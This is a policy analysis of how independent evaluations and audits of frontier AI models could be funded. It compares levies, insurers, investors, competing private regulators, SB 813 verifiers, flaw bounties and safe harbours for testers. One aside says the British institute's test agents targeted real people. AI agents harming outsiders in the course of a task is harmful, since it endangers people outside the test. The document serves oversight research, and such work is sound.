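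*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine American and European auditing systems. Governments tend to be more involved when the possible harm is severe and uncertain, claims are costly to check and the information is sensitive. In aviation, for example, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies supervise them. The comparison shows who does the work in each industry, but not which system works best.

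For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could do more of the routine work. In the United States or the European Union, the public role might require hundreds of employees, paid for by a mix of taxes and industry fees.

The American institute is much smaller than that. If five developers each released six models a year, and ten people spent four weeks testing each model, the work would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 25 people working for a year. At AVERI's cost per head, that would come to $11.6 million, more than the institute's budget.

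A small budget can undermine even a compulsory test. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework in which the American institute would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A government could thus weaken the rule without repealing it, by cutting the institute's funding.

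Governments also favour some subjects, such as security, and tests of bias or environmental damage could lose their funding after an election. A levy reserved by law for testing would be somewhat harder to redirect, but the PCAOB's experience shows that officials can still reduce it.

### Insurers and investors

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, rather than the companies being audited, could pay auditors. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate report. Developers might still look for the most lenient insurer, but leniency would cost that insurer more than it costs an auditor, because the insurer has to pay the claims when a danger is missed and the auditor has already collected its fee.

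The limit on the policy weakens this incentive. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and the policy covers only $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay $10 million. A test that leads the developer to halve the risk would save the insurer an expected $5 million and society $50 million. The insurer would therefore pay for some testing, but far less than the danger justifies.

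A developer that doesn't need insurance can refuse an insurer's test. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require any frontier developer that sells to them to have explicit insurance for AI risks. Extending this requirement to all frontier developers would give insurers more influence, but only if they were willing to offer the insurance, and many currently prefer to exclude AI.

Investors could commission a test before buying shares. In July, Claims Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public within a year. The banks managing such a sale could choose an evaluator and pay it from the money raised. A fee of 0.1 percent on a $10 billion sale would be $10 million.

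Share buyers would benefit from learning about a hidden danger, but existing shareholders might lose money if the result became public before they sold. Someone representing the buyers would therefore need to choose the evaluator. Even then, the buyers would mainly want to know how much a flaw could cost the company, and a one-off share sale couldn't pay for continuous testing. Investor-paid credit ratings also had a free-rider problem, since investors could copy a rating without paying for it.

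### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, proposes that a government set the results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could impose fines or require audits. Clark and Hadfield developed the proposal further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

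Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would no longer have to write detailed technical rules. In banking, for instance, it might set a minimum level of consumer access to credit and let regulators work out how AI companies should meet it. A regulator that failed to achieve the required results would lose its licence.

The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, and other regulators would then relax their standards to keep customers. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that private regulators might collude with one another or help their customers cheat. They propose that the government supervise the regulators' results. They argue that watching five or ten regulators is easier than watching 1,000 AI companies, and that each regulator has a reason to expose rivals that win customers by cheating.

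This remedy works best for harms that happen often enough to measure. Suppose each customer of a strict regulator has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and each customer of a lax one has a 2 percent chance. Five developers would have a 78 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe under the strict regulator and a 60 percent chance under the lax one. A government that waited for results would struggle to tell the two regulators apart.

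The government could instead give each regulator models with deliberately hidden flaws and count how many flaws the regulator finds. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for this kind of proficiency testing. If one regulator usually found eight of ten flaws and another found five, the government would learn the difference without waiting for an accident, though the hidden flaws might not resemble real ones.

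An extra layer of regulators would also help less at the frontier. Supervising five regulators instead of 1,000 companies would save a government a great deal of work, but there are only about five frontier developers.

How regulators are paid matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a mathematical model of such a market, assuming the government can make every AI company use a regulator. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would have less reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", which reward a regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. Careless regulators would lose the reward, and no regulator's income would depend on how many failures it found.

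### Verification organisations

American legislators have taken up a milder version of the idea. Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, describes the scheme in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set standards, and licensed independent verification organisations would check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would volunteer for these checks to earn a trusted certificate and "legal clarity".

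An early version of SB 813 offered developers a large legal reward for having their models certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Ball (2025), a fellow at Fathom, similarly proposed protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

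This could create demand for tests without public money. If the protection saved a developer an expected $80 million in damages, the developer would be willing to pay $1 million for a certificate. But it would also have less reason to fix dangers that the certificate didn't cover. The public would benefit only if the tests prevented more harm than the weaker threat of a lawsuit allowed, and a lenient verifier could make that unlikely.

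California dropped the presumption before passing the law. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in court. The law sets up a system for approving verifiers but doesn't provide a new source of money for them. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result. It must report each year any funding changes that could affect its independence. BSA, the software trade group, welcomed amendments that removed a proposed state commission and minimum safety standards, though it still considered the law premature.

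Federal proposals would create more demand for testing. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill described by Kalkar and colleagues, would require large developers to have a licensed verifier assess them every six months. Under a separate draft, the Great American AI Act, developers would hire their own licensed auditors (DLA Piper, 2026). Licences would keep out unqualified auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient qualified one. Connecticut is trying a smaller pilot scheme, for which the state can select up to five verifiers.

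### Making tests cheaper

Some reforms would get more testing from the same money. A developer, government or fund could offer a reward for each serious flaw and pay only when somebody finds one. Suppose a week's search costs a tester $6,000 in labour and has a 2 percent chance of success. The reward would have to exceed $300,000 to make the search worthwhile. If AI tools cut the cost of a week's search to $1,500, that threshold would fall to $75,000.

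Rewards for finding flaws give testers a strong reason to look for them, but they suit clear failures, such as a working jailbreak, much better than disputed ones. Testers are paid only if they find a flaw, so rewards won't fund careful evidence that a model is safe. A developer has little reason to offer more than a flaw would cost it, and it would have to compete with the buyers who already pay for unpublished software flaws. A public fund could top up the reward for flaws that mainly endanger outsiders.

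Legal protection for independent testers would cost the state very little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing access. If a test costs $5,000 and carries a 1 percent chance of a $1 million legal bill, the expected legal cost is twice the cost of the test. A "safe harbour" law could protect people who test in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues recommend such protection because it would bring out information that developers don't disclose.

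Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to testers who follow established good practice, so that victims aren't left without a remedy. The limit matters because a test with no malicious purpose can still go wrong, as it did when the British institute's agents targeted real people. Protection also doesn't give testers access to unreleased models. Thurnherr and colleagues propose brokers to connect evaluators with developers, which could at least spare small evaluators some of the work of arranging access.

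Evaluators could also share a secure facility. If five evaluators each spent $3 million a year on separate facilities, and a shared one cost $5 million a year, together they would save $10 million a year. Shared tools would also make their results easier to compare. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, so some of the savings would have to go on security.

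AI systems can do some of the work, such as reading long records of what agents did. This isn't always cheap, since the $400,000 in tokens for METR's investigation would have bought about 2,700 hours of skilled work at $150 an hour. But it may be the only practical way to search very large records. Evaluators would also have to check the AI's work, especially if the AI came from the company under investigation. Such a model might miss the same problems as the model being tested, and the company could withdraw the free credits. A common fund could pay for a rival's model instead.

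### How the proposals compare

A compulsory levy combined with assigned evaluators and repeated tests does best on the four criteria, but only if the law also gives those evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions this design needs don't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. The ratings below are therefore judgments about how each design would probably work for frontier AI.

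| Proposal | Independent of the tested company? | Enough money? | Does payment rise with risk? | Reason to find flaws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | Partly, as members can leave | Yes, if the largest developers join | Loosely, through capital spending | Moderate |
| Compulsory levy with assigned evaluators | Yes | Yes, about $100 million a year at 0.1% of revenue | Partly, if fees reflect the work needed | Strong if others repeat some tests |
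| Industry-financed standards body | Partly, depending on its board | Probably | Depends on the fees | Moderate |
| Taxes | Yes, but not of the government | Depends on the budget | Only if officials direct it there | Moderate |
| Insurers pay | Mostly | Only if developers need cover and insurers offer it | Yes, up to the policy limit | Strong for insured losses |
| Investors pay | Mostly, if buyers choose the evaluator | For occasional tests | Only for risks to the company's value | Strong for buyers, weak for sellers |
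| Competing private regulators | Weak unless government supervises closely | Yes, if companies must use one | Depends on the targets | Strong if missed flaws cost them their licence |
| Voluntary verification, as in SB 813 | Weak, as developers choose and pay | Uncertain | No | Weak to moderate |
| Rewards for flaws | Yes, if a public fund pays | For narrow searches | Yes, if rewards reflect the harm | Very strong for clear flaws |
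| Legal protection | Helps outsiders who test released models | Adds none, but lowers legal costs | No | Removes a reason to stay silent |
| Shared facilities | Depends on who runs them | Adds none, but lowers fixed costs | No | No direct effect |
| AI systems that run tests | Weak if the tested company supplies them | Adds none, but saves labour | No | No direct effect |
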